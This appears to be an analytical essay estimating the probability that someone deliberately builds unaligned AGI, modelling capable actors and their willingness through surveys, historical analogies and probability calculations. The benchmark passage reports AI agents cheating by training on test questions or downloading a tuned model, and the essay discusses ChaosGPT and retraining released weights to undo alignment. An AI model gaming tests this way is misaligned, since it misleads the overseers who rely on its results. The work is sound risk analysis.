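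If somebody released an AGI's weights, other actors would only have to pay to run it and change its goals. Even an aligned AGI could then be used to build an unaligned one deliberately, if further training could undo the alignment. The release would lower the cost of obtaining an AGI more in one day than years of cheaper chips and better algorithms could. A forecast based on the cost of training from scratch would not account for this drop.

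### AI agents in place of experts

AI systems that can do machine-learning research might let an outsider rent expertise along with the chips. *PostTrainBench* measures a small part of that work by giving an AI agent a base model and ten hours on one H100 to improve the model's performance on a given test. The agent has to find its own methods and data.

The best agent in the published results scores 27.9%, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' developers. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly six months, and newer agents have probably narrowed the gap further. Agents sometimes beat the developers on single skills. One raised a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But some agents cheated by training on the test questions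 or downloading an already-tuned model.

A frontier training run takes far more computing than ten hours on one chip. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can keep a run going on thousands of chips or invent new methods. An outsider would need that expertise to build AGI from scratch, but much less of it to modify a released model. Clark expects that within two years agents will be able to find an open-weight model and improve it for a given purpose on their own.

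For now, agents probably help the leading companies most. Epoch AI points out that these companies can run more copies of the best systems on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stays the same. They can also test more of the agents' ideas, because they have more chips for experiments.

But agents can widen the lead and still increase N. A mediocre automated researcher adds little to a laboratory full of experts, but it may be the only researcher an outsider has. A company that runs an agent can refuse to let it help with a dangerous project, so agents with open weights would matter most to an actor that wants unaligned AGI.

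### Who controls the chips

Neither know-how nor a released model is much use without AI chips, and a few companies own most of them. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These two, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%.

Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these owners, because they own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, while Meta has no cloud business. A newcomer that wants a hundred thousand chips at once therefore has only a few companies to ask, and those companies could agree to turn certain customers away, or a government could order them to.

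The remaining 29% is nearly six million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 2.5% of those six million for 100 days. But the chips are spread among many owners, and most are already in use.

Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% in five years.

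Computing capacity can also become easier to get. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late November 2026, although other figures still showed rents for the H100 rising. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some startups were quietly trying to sublet capacity they had rented. Subletting lets an outsider avoid the big cloud companies, at least for smaller runs. An outsider can also avoid them by spreading a run over machines in different places. Clark covers a project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way.

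For Chinese actors, governments matter as much as owners. AsiaOne reported that the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. Chinese developers can respond by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or waiting for domestic ones to improve. The restrictions therefore make advanced chips more expensive for some developers and unavailable to others.

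### Passing every test

Let Bᵢ be the amount that actor i can spend and C(t) what AGI costs the most efficient developer at time t. Let mᵢ be the actor's handicap, which is 1 for that developer and perhaps 61 for an outsider with poor methods and data. N is then the number of actors that meet all three conditions:

- Bᵢ ≥ mᵢ × C(t), so the actor can pay despite its handicap.
- The actor has the people to carry out the project, or AI agents that can replace them.
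- Somebody will supply enough chips, or the actor already owns them.

N can't be larger than the number of actors that meet the most restrictive condition. In the invented example below, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, and the number of actors able to pay grows by the same factor. The number with the right people grows by half each year, and the number with access to chips doubles.

| Year | Can pay | Have the people | Can get the chips | Upper limit on N |
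|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 203 | 45 | 120 | 45 |
| 3 | 911 | 68 | 240 | 68 |

Money limits the number of capable actors at first, but from the first year on the limit is the shortage of the right people, so a faster fall in cost would not add any actors. Suppose each capable actor independently has a 0.1% chance of deliberately building unaligned AGI. The chance that at least one does so is 60% if we count everyone who can pay in year 3, but no more than 6.6% if the shortage of people limits the count to at most 68. The true number could be lower, since some actors with the right people may lack money or chips.

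If somebody publishes a model in year 3 that makes the expert team unnecessary, the limit on N jumps from 68 to 240 and the highest possible chance rises from 6.6% to 21%, even though prices stay the same. Falling costs had kept increasing the number of actors who could pay while expert teams were scarce, and many of those actors would now need nothing else.

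## How willing capable actors might be

An actor with the money, people and chips to build AGI may not want to build an unaligned one. Nobody has measured p, the chance that such an actor ever builds one on purpose. Public statements and surveys are mainly evidence about the first of p's four factors (wanting the outcome, trying, succeeding and not being stopped). Attempts at mass destruction show how often actors who want such an outcome try to bring it about. The histories of nuclear weapons, gene editing and cloning reflect all four factors at once, though the costs and rewards of those technologies differ from those of AGI.

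### What successionists say

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent scientist to defend AI succession. In a 2023 talk on the subject he said that AIs could displace humans from existence and that people should not resist. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists the four premises he gave in a later speech:

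- Humanity has no consensus on how to run the world.
- People will eventually create true intelligence.
- It will surpass present human intelligence.
- Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

In the abstract of his 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton adds that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

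The four premises are predictions, so someone could accept them all and still regret the result. Sutton also expects people to do well. He told the Shanghai audience that AI and human flourishing could both come from "decentralized cooperation". In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, a startup that aims to build AGI, so he is closer to being a capable actor than most successionists. But approving of succession in a lecture is very different from planning to build a system that would harm people.

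Google's co-founder Larry Page has said almost nothing in public about his views, which are known from people who argued with him. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a party at which Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Elon Musk, who argued the other side, says that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk has since written something similar to Page's view. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to the people left behind. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity.

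Accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, have been more explicit. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", according to its founding notes. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis goes further in "The Silicon Man" (quoted in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo 2026), writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and treating humanity's extinction as part of its purpose.

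Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, promotes a milder version. He argues that advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco. According to an account reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told guests that it was about a "posthuman transition", not AGI that remains a tool forever. Not everyone at these events agrees with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a Worthy Successor symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

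### Which of these views would count

These people want different things, and only some of them would deliberately build unaligned AGI if they could. *Vox* defines successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to keep AIs down or align them with human values, even if humans go extinct. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that this definition leaves out a larger group in Silicon Valley, who want posthumans to take over but hope to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. They need an AI that serves them, so they have a strong reason to align it, at least with their own wishes.

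The investor Peter Thiel may belong to that group. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that he hesitated at length when a *New York Times* interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Asked again whether it should survive, he said yes, which is what a survey would have recorded, and went on to describe a radical transformation of the human body and mind.

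| View | What its holders want | Would building for it be a deliberate unaligned build? |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Humans survive and a benevolent AI runs the world | No, since the builder aims to preserve humanity |
| Transformation | Humans become digital or enhanced beings | Depends on what happens to people who decline |
| Worthy successor | A wiser or more valuable AI replaces humanity | Yes, if the builder does not aim for humans to survive |
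| Indifference | Intelligence or complexity grows, in whatever form | Yes |
| Destruction | Humanity ends | Yes |

Someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity, and thinks it must be conscious, wise or kind, faces a problem about as difficult as ordinary alignment and has the same reason to wait until it is solved. Faggella has said that he would slow AI down if necessary to get the right successor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him among successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction. A person who is indifferent to what comes next has no such reason to wait, because almost any AGI will do. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* concedes that many versions of successionism are obviously bad, but thinks it illegitimate to rule out every version now. That is a position in moral philosophy, and few people who hold it would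 start building AGI because of it.

Handover is much more popular than succession and is easy to confuse with it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an informal estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports giving an aligned AI control of humanity's future. Even if the estimate is right, supporting handover is no reason to count these people in p, since they want the AI to look after humanity.

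Outright successionism seems rare among people who work on AI. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that everyone could disappear as long as something better took over, but she doesn't think the view is common. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Qureshi presented, recalled a man at a conference who worried less about what would happen to humans after AGI than about humans staying in charge: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Sun didn't think the belief was common inside AI laboratories either.

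Successionism may spread. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who work on AI, or simply watch it advance, find the risks painful to think about, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. If so, successionism would become more appealing as AGI got closer and more frightening. An early case of organised devotion to AI was Way of the Future, a church the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 for the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It attracted few followers and closed after a few years.

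### What surveys can and cannot measure

About 7% of Americans say that human extinction within a century would be good. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports three studies in which participants said whether it would be good, bad or neither.

| Sample | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first study | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% |
| China | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
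| United States, second study | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% |

The second American study had 251 participants, so 6.8% is 17 people. Some of them may have answered carelessly or as a joke. In a 2013 poll by Public Policy Polling, 4% of American voters said they believed that shape-shifting reptilian people controlled the world, and any survey result of a few percent could include such answers. Others among the 17 may have been thinking of wildlife or of a gradual decline in births. The question was not about AI or about causing extinction.

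The quarter who answered "neither" could matter as much as the 7%, since a builder needs only to be indifferent. But calling extinction neutral in a questionnaire doesn't mean a person would accept it in practice. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that they thought humanity needed to prevent extinction. Participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. This suggests that most of them cared more about the people who would die than about lost future generations, but the first concern is enough to stop a person from causing extinction.

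Polls about AI suggest the same thing. In a Blue Rose Research survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, described in Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports another survey of 2,000 adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 5% are not necessarily successionists, since a person can oppose regulation because they expect AI to be safe. These polls are better evidence about the last factor of p, the chance that nobody intervenes, because they show that a government wanting to stop a dangerous project would have public support.

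Researchers are the more relevant group, but surveys of them mostly cover how likely they think a disaster is, and seldom whether they would object to one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of these experts, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Safety researchers gave an average rating of 4.71, while the averages for academics and engineers were between 3.7 and 4.0.

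Participants in the same survey who agreed that "we should develop AGI soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 2.76 for the whole sample. This suggests that they favored building AGI soon partly because they thought the danger was manageable. Their optimism makes accidents more likely, but it isn't evidence that they want unaligned AGI.

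### The few who would choose destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion from everyday materials, such as glass and sand. Most people would not use it, but he argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that some fraction would choose any action, however immoral or self-defeating. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". On his argument, if enough people have the means to destroy civilisation, at least one of them will be willing to do it.

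The argument establishes that some people in a population of billions would be willing to build AGI, but not what fraction. It is consistent with both one in ten thousand and one in a hundred million. With 10,000 capable actors, the higher fraction makes a builder likely and the lower one makes a builder very unlikely. The fraction may also be smaller among capable actors than in the whole population. Willing people may be too disorganised, poor or ill to train an AI, and the traits that make people want to destroy everything may also keep them from raising $10 million.

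Political psychologists have tried to measure something close to the residual. Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux devised a "need for chaos" scale, with items such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". In an early version of their work, 24% of respondents agreed with that item, but scores on the whole scale cluster near the bottom. On the seven-item version, the most common score was the lowest possible one, according to research cited in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*. People who score high are mostly angry about their own society and their place in it, and wanting to destroy institutions and start again is different from wanting to end the species.

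A survey on civil war helps to estimate how rarely such talk leads to action. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA* reports that in 2023, 3.8% of 9,385 American adults agreed strongly or very strongly that the country "needs a civil war to set things right", equivalent to nearly ten million people. The Government Accountability Office counted about 9,000 open FBI domestic terrorism cases in 2021. Even if every case had involved a different person from the ten million, fewer than one in a thousand of them would have been under investigation, and an investigation does not imply an attempt. No single person can start a civil war, which discourages trying, but the second factor of p can evidently be far below 1% when acting involves sacrifice and danger.

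### When trying is free, and when it costs a fortune

Auto-GPT, released at the end of March 2023, made it easy to give a language model a goal and let it set its own sub-goals and act on them with tools such as web search. Within about a week, someone anonymous had told a modified version, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. A YouTube channel posted a video of it on 5 April. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* identifies the underlying model as GPT-3.5. According to Know Your Meme, ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons, failed to recruit other AI tools and posted tweets.

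ChaosGPT's creator may well have meant it as a joke or a warning, and could be confident that GPT-3.5 would achieve nothing. But the case shows that someone will give an AI a destructive goal when doing so takes only one line of text. Within about a month, Auto-GPT had more than 100,000 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. One known ChaosGPT among that many interested people gives a floor of roughly one in 100,000 for setting such a goal, in jest or otherwise. That rate is almost no evidence about who would spend years and a fortune pursuing one.

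The nearest case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalyptic war that his followers would survive. Aum had around 10,000 members in Japan and assets that reached an estimated $1 billion. It recruited trained chemists and biologists and tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, but its attacks with them hurt nobody. In March 1995 members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. So an organised group did try, at great expense and with expert help. Its biological programme failed at the third factor of p, success. The police raided Aum's compounds two days after the subway attack.

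Aum was one of many thousands of religious movements and rich organisations of its time. Its leader, Asahara, found scientists who would work for him, which shows that destructive people need not be isolated or incompetent.

ChaosGPT and Aum suggest that p depends on price. In the four-step argument, a falling cost adds actors but leaves each one's p unchanged. But a person who would never spend $10 million on an unaligned AGI might spend $50, especially out of curiosity or spite. If open weights ever let people obtain an AGI cheaply and retrain it, both the number of people able to do so and the share of them who try would rise.

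### States that could have built the bomb

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of nuclear latency, the capacity to build such weapons. They measured it by looking for plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They found that 31 countries had that capacity between 1939 and 2012, and 10 of them (32%) acquired bombs: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

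Experts had expected more nuclear powers than there turned out to be. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel, which has never declared its weapons, and India, which had tested a device. Today there are nine, not counting South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs.

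Governments worked to keep the number low, and their measures affected different factors of p:

- American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.
- Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised not to build one, which raised the political cost of trying.
- American pressure ended programmes in South Korea and Taiwan after they had begun.
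- International inspectors made secret programmes harder to hide, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Kennedy feared that outcome "unless we are successful" in controlling the spread. A forecaster in 1963 who assumed that states' willingness was fixed would have been wrong about the next decade, and anyone who assumes that p is fixed for AGI could make the same mistake.

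However, 32% is a poor estimate of p, because a bomb is useful even to a state that never intends to use it. Acquiring one resembles building AGI for national advantage, while deliberately building unaligned AGI resembles using an arsenal to destroy humanity, which none of the ten states has done. But zero out of ten is weak evidence, because even if each state had a 26% chance of doing so, there would be a 5% chance that none did.

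The comparison also makes restraint look easier than it may be with AGI. Yudkowsky pointed out the difference in raw materials. An enrichment plant also has few other uses, while a project to build unaligned AGI looks like any other AI project until its builders decide what to train it for. All 31 actors were states, whose leaders had countries to lose. And the nuclear order survived ten failures of restraint, whereas keeping two-thirds of capable actors from building unaligned AGI might not be enough.

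### Edited and cloned babies

Some cases in biology involve smaller actors. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Laboratories everywhere had been using his tool, CRISPR, for about five years. Nobody has counted the groups that could have done the same. If there were 1,000, which is not an absurd estimate, about 0.1% went ahead. If only 100 had the necessary skills in both gene editing and fertility treatment, the share was 1%.

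He Jiankui's colleagues and the authorities did not stop him in time. He forged an ethics approval, and although several foreign scientists knew of his plans, the public learned of the experiment only after the girls were born. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Scientists also had little to gain from editing embryos, because couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by choosing among unedited ones. A scientist who broke the norm could expect to lose their career.

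He Jiankui expected admiration and thought he was helping, but most of his peers disagreed, so his case is closer to the unilateralist's curse than to deliberate harm. Restraint has also weakened since. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If investors come to expect a profit, the share of capable groups that proceed will probably rise even if the science doesn't change.

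People have tried to clone humans and apparently failed. After Dolly the cloned sheep was born in 1996, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced plans to clone a human. Clonaid, a company founded by a UFO religion, announced in December 2002 that it had produced a cloned girl, but never supplied evidence. There is still no confirmed human clone, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few women would agree to supply eggs and carry pregnancies at that failure rate.

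Bans and norms against human cloning were much easier to uphold because cloning is biologically difficult and few people want it, since nearly everyone who wants a child has better options. Demand for AGI is much stronger. Companies are spending enormous sums on it because a working system would be so valuable, and their spending makes chips, methods and open models cheaper for the few who want an unaligned AGI. A rogue cloner, by contrast, had to develop much of the technique alone, and each failure involved a patient who could complain.

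Almost everyone, though, has little to gain from *deliberately* building an unaligned AGI, because a builder who loses control of it gains nothing unless they value what it does afterward. The incentive is therefore weaker than it was for nuclear weapons, which gave the states that built them security.

### Who has to agree

A large company can't easily build an unaligned AGI on purpose, because hundreds of people would have to go along with it or fail to notice. Employees have shown they can block their leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days, after more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees threatened to leave. They used that power to keep a popular boss, but employees could also use it to oppose a project that alarmed them.

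A single employee can also raise the alarm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the reaction that September to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, and the question reached lawmakers and investors. Coxon was leaving a company that says it wants to prevent a catastrophe, and an employee who learned that their employer was trying to cause one would have a far stronger reason to speak.

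Suppose each member of a team independently has a 7% chance of accepting an unaligned build, about the share of Americans who call extinction good. The chance that three people chosen at random would all accept it is 0.03%, and for ten it is about three in a trillion. But teams do not form at random. Aum's leader selected followers who shared his beliefs and dealt violently with some who wanted to leave. In a company, perhaps only the few people who set the final training objective would need to know that the build was unaligned, and even fewer if AI agents did most of the work.

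Governments can provide a further check, though they do not always want to. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compiles five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. President Donald Trump nevertheless rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He objected to slowing American companies in general, and it is hard to imagine him tolerating a project that openly aimed to replace humanity. But officials who do not monitor AI projects closely may not find out about a secret one.

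States themselves probably have a low p. A dictator needs fewer people's consent than an elected leader, but usually wants to stay in power, and an AGI that served nobody would threaten that. A ruler about to lose everything might be more willing to build one.

A lone builder who works from a released model and rents a few chips may have no employees who could object, no investors who would ask questions, and no need for a purchase large enough for a government to notice. The checks that make p small for today's dozen or so developers would mostly be missing for the actors who become able to build AGI as costs fall.

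Capable actors are also people who chose to pursue AGI. A participant in the discussion of Bergal's post doubted Shah's 1% figure because of two people who wanted to build AGI. One said it was "morally good for AGI to increase complexity in the universe", and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies to build this thing". The first sounds indifferent to humans, but the second may only be ruthless, since many ambitious people would accept casualties for a machine that serves them.

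Selection can work in the other direction too. Many founders of today's leading laboratories entered the field because they feared somebody else would build AGI carelessly. As training gets cheaper, people who haven't devoted their lives to AGI will become able to build it, and their views should be closer to the general public's. The two people in that discussion are therefore least representative of the later actors, who make up most of N.

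### A range for p

The table gives low and high estimates, based on judgement, of each factor for actors that face different costs and checks. For an individual, the 7% in the first column comes from the extinction surveys, and the 1% is lower to allow for careless answers. The 0.1% for trying is about the upper limit implied by the comparison with civil war, and the 50% applies to a build so cheap that trying resembles starting ChaosGPT.

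| Actor | Wants it | Tries | Succeeds | Nobody stops it | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or state | 0.5–5% | 0.1–5% | 50–90% | 10–50% | 0.000025% | 0.11% |
| Individual or small group, costly build | 1–7% | 0.1–10% | 20–50% | 50–90% | 0.0001% | 0.32% |
| Individual or small group, cheap build | 1–7% | 1–50% | 50–90% | 50–90% | 0.0025% | 2.8% |

The lowest and highest values are unlikely because they require all four factors to be at the same extreme. For individuals and small groups, a range of 0.001% to 1% is easier to defend, with p lower if AGI is expensive to build and higher if it is cheap. Shah's 1% is at the top of this range, as expected, since it also includes accidents. If p were the same for all such actors, an even chance of a deliberate unaligned build would take 69 of them at 1%, and about 69,000 at 0.001%.

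The least certain factor is the chance that an actor who wants the outcome actually tries. It varies 50- to 100-fold within each row, far more than any other factor, and no survey measures it. People who have wanted to destroy humanity and decided against it would know best, but they have little reason to tell a researcher.

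## When actors are not independent or not alike

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that capable actors decide independently and that each has the same known probability p of building AGI. If the actors share a p that nobody knows, putting its expected value into the formula overstates the chance that at least one of them builds AGI. If they are independent but have different known values of p, using the average of those values understates that chance.

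### A shared p that nobody knows

Suppose p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and the true value is the same for every actor. The average is 1%, and at that value the formula gives 100 actors a 63% chance of producing a builder. But if p is 0, nobody ever builds, and if p is 2%, the chance is 87%. The overall chance is half of that, about 43%, and adding actors can never raise it above 50%.

Uncertainty about a shared p makes it more likely that nobody builds AGI. With many actors, raising p from 1% to 2% adds little, because a build was already likely and its probability can't exceed 100%, while lowering p from 1% to 0 removes the whole risk. The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of (1 − p)^N over the possible values of p, where N is the number of actors, is never smaller than its value at the average p.

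The same thing happens, more mildly, when p can't be exactly 0. Take the Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has density 99(1 − p)^98. Its mean is again 1%, and it gives an 80% chance that p lies between about 0.1% and 2.3%. Averaging over it gives

P(nobody builds) = ∫₀¹ 99(1 − p)^98 (1 − p)^N dp = 99/(99 + N)

The table shows the chance that at least one actor builds. The average p is 1% in every column.

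| Actors | p is known to be 1% | p drawn from Beta(1, 99) | p is 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.999% | 99.0% | 50.0% |

Uncertainty about p barely changes the chance that at least one of ten actors succeeds, but it greatly increases the number of actors needed for near-certainty. Under the Beta distribution, a 95% chance requires about 1,900 actors instead of 300, and a 99% chance requires about 9,800 instead of 460.

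When actors share an unknown probability p of building AGI, each one that doesn't build it is evidence that p is low. Drawing balls from a bag gives the same numbers as the Beta distribution, if each draw is an actor and a red ball means that actor builds AGI. The bag starts with one red ball and 99 black ones, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red is 1% at first, 0.5% if the first 100 balls are all black, and about 0.09% if the first 1,000 are. A red ball will eventually be drawn, but it can take a very long time.

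The Beta distribution implies a correlation of 1/101, or about 1%, between any two actors. If we learned that one actor had built AGI, our estimate for another would rise from 1% to about 2%. Nobody could detect a correlation this weak by watching a few dozen actors, yet it lowers the chance of a build from 99.996% to 91%. The correlation is also about 1% when p is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, but in that case the chance of a build can't exceed 50%, however many actors there are. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the chance of a build. As the number of actors grows, that chance approaches the probability that p is above zero. For any given N, a p far below 1/N has almost the same effect as a p of zero.

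If we know nothing about how the actors' decisions are related, we can infer very little from the average p about the chance that at least one of them builds AGI. For 100 actors at 1% each, that chance could be anywhere from 1%, if they all do the same thing, to 100%, if exactly one of them always builds. Something like the second case could happen if a successionist held back whenever somebody else seemed about to build, but felt obliged to act when everyone else refused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that the probabilities of three kinds of existential catastrophe can't simply be multiplied, because they may not be independent.

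### Known differences between actors

Now suppose that p is 2% for 50 of the 100 actors and 0 for the other 50, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one builds AGI is 63.6%, slightly more than if p were 1% for all 100. It was 43% in the earlier case, where p was equally likely to be 2% for all 100 actors or 0 for all of them.

Concentrating the same total in fewer actors raises the chance further.

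| Who is willing, among 100 actors | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| All 100, at 1% each | 63.4% |
| 10, at 10% each | 65.1% |
| 4, at 25% each | 68.4% |
| 2, at 50% each | 75% |
| 1, at 100% | 100% |

If actors decide independently, the probability that none of them builds AGI is the product of their individual chances of not building. For a given average p, this product is largest when every actor has the same p, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Differences between actors have little effect until some have a p well above 10%.

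Sotos writes that any spread of P, his annual version of p, around its mean makes a civilisation less likely to survive, so his own figures are the best case. That is true if each person has their own P, but the opposite is true if everybody shares one P and the spread describes our uncertainty about it. Sotos gives the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, which gives a 50% chance that somebody does so within 231 years. If they all shared a P that was equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the chance over 231 years would be 37.5%, and it would never reach 50%.

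The last row of the table also assumes that we know the group contains a determined builder. If each of the 100 actors instead had an independent 1% chance of being one, the estimate would again be 63.4%. Evidence that a particular capable actor is determined to build would therefore raise the estimate, but the general observation that people vary does not.

### What ties decisions together

Any of the four factors of p (wanting the outcome, trying, succeeding and not being stopped) can depend on something all the actors share. In the earlier invented example, outsiders fail to stop 40% of the builds that would otherwise succeed, p is 0.1%, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 actors builds AGI. The 95% figure assumes that whether outsiders stop one actor is independent of whether they stop another. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that global monitoring catches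 everyone and a 40% chance that it catches no one. Each actor's p is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone builds AGI can't exceed 40%.

**Law** falls between these extremes because it binds actors within a country together but not actors in different countries. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in their 2013 working paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, that deferring to national laws moves the problem from individual actors to nations. The nation with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. If 200 countries each had an independent 2% chance of leaving a serious gap in their laws, the chance of at least one gap would be 98%, and a determined builder could move to a country that had one. If every country enforced a treaty in the same way, a gap would appear in all of them or in none.

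**A shared taboo** can change many decisions at once, as it seems to have done with edited and cloned babies. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused. The journals made this agreement, which was not legally binding, after two studies early this century that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons.

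However, a taboo doesn't bind people who reject it. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. The four governments had similar reasons for secrecy, so their restraint was poor evidence of what a magazine that opposed secrecy would do. Restraint among today's large AI developers may be equally poor evidence of what later actors will do.

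**A visible disaster** would probably lower p for most actors at once. Sotos leaves near misses out of his model but mentions that P might change on planets that see a sister planet destroy itself. If somebody tried to build an unaligned AGI and killed thousands of people before others stopped it, governments would watch for the next attempt and most potential builders would be frightened. A few might be encouraged because the attempt had nearly worked.

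**Imitation** makes attempts cluster. For a given average p, clustering lowers the chance of at least one attempt. But imitation can also raise the average by persuading people who would not otherwise have tried, so the total risk may go up. Only imitation of plans and failed attempts matters here, because copying a successful build doesn't change whether at least one happens.

A single published method makes attempts succeed or fail together. If everyone had to retrain the same open-weight model, and there were a 30% chance that its safeguards withstood all retraining, the chance that anyone built AGI could not exceed 70%, however many tried. But publishing the method would also increase N and make each attempt more likely to succeed, so it would usually increase the overall danger.

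Well-meaning actors may also depend on one another because each thinks about what the others will do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies a 1998 result by Feddersen and Pesendorfer to the unilateralist's curse. It shows that if all the other agents act on their own impressions, the remaining agent does better by not doing the same. This is because an agent's choice decides the outcome only when everyone else has held back, which is also the reason Bostrom and colleagues give for lowering one's own estimate.

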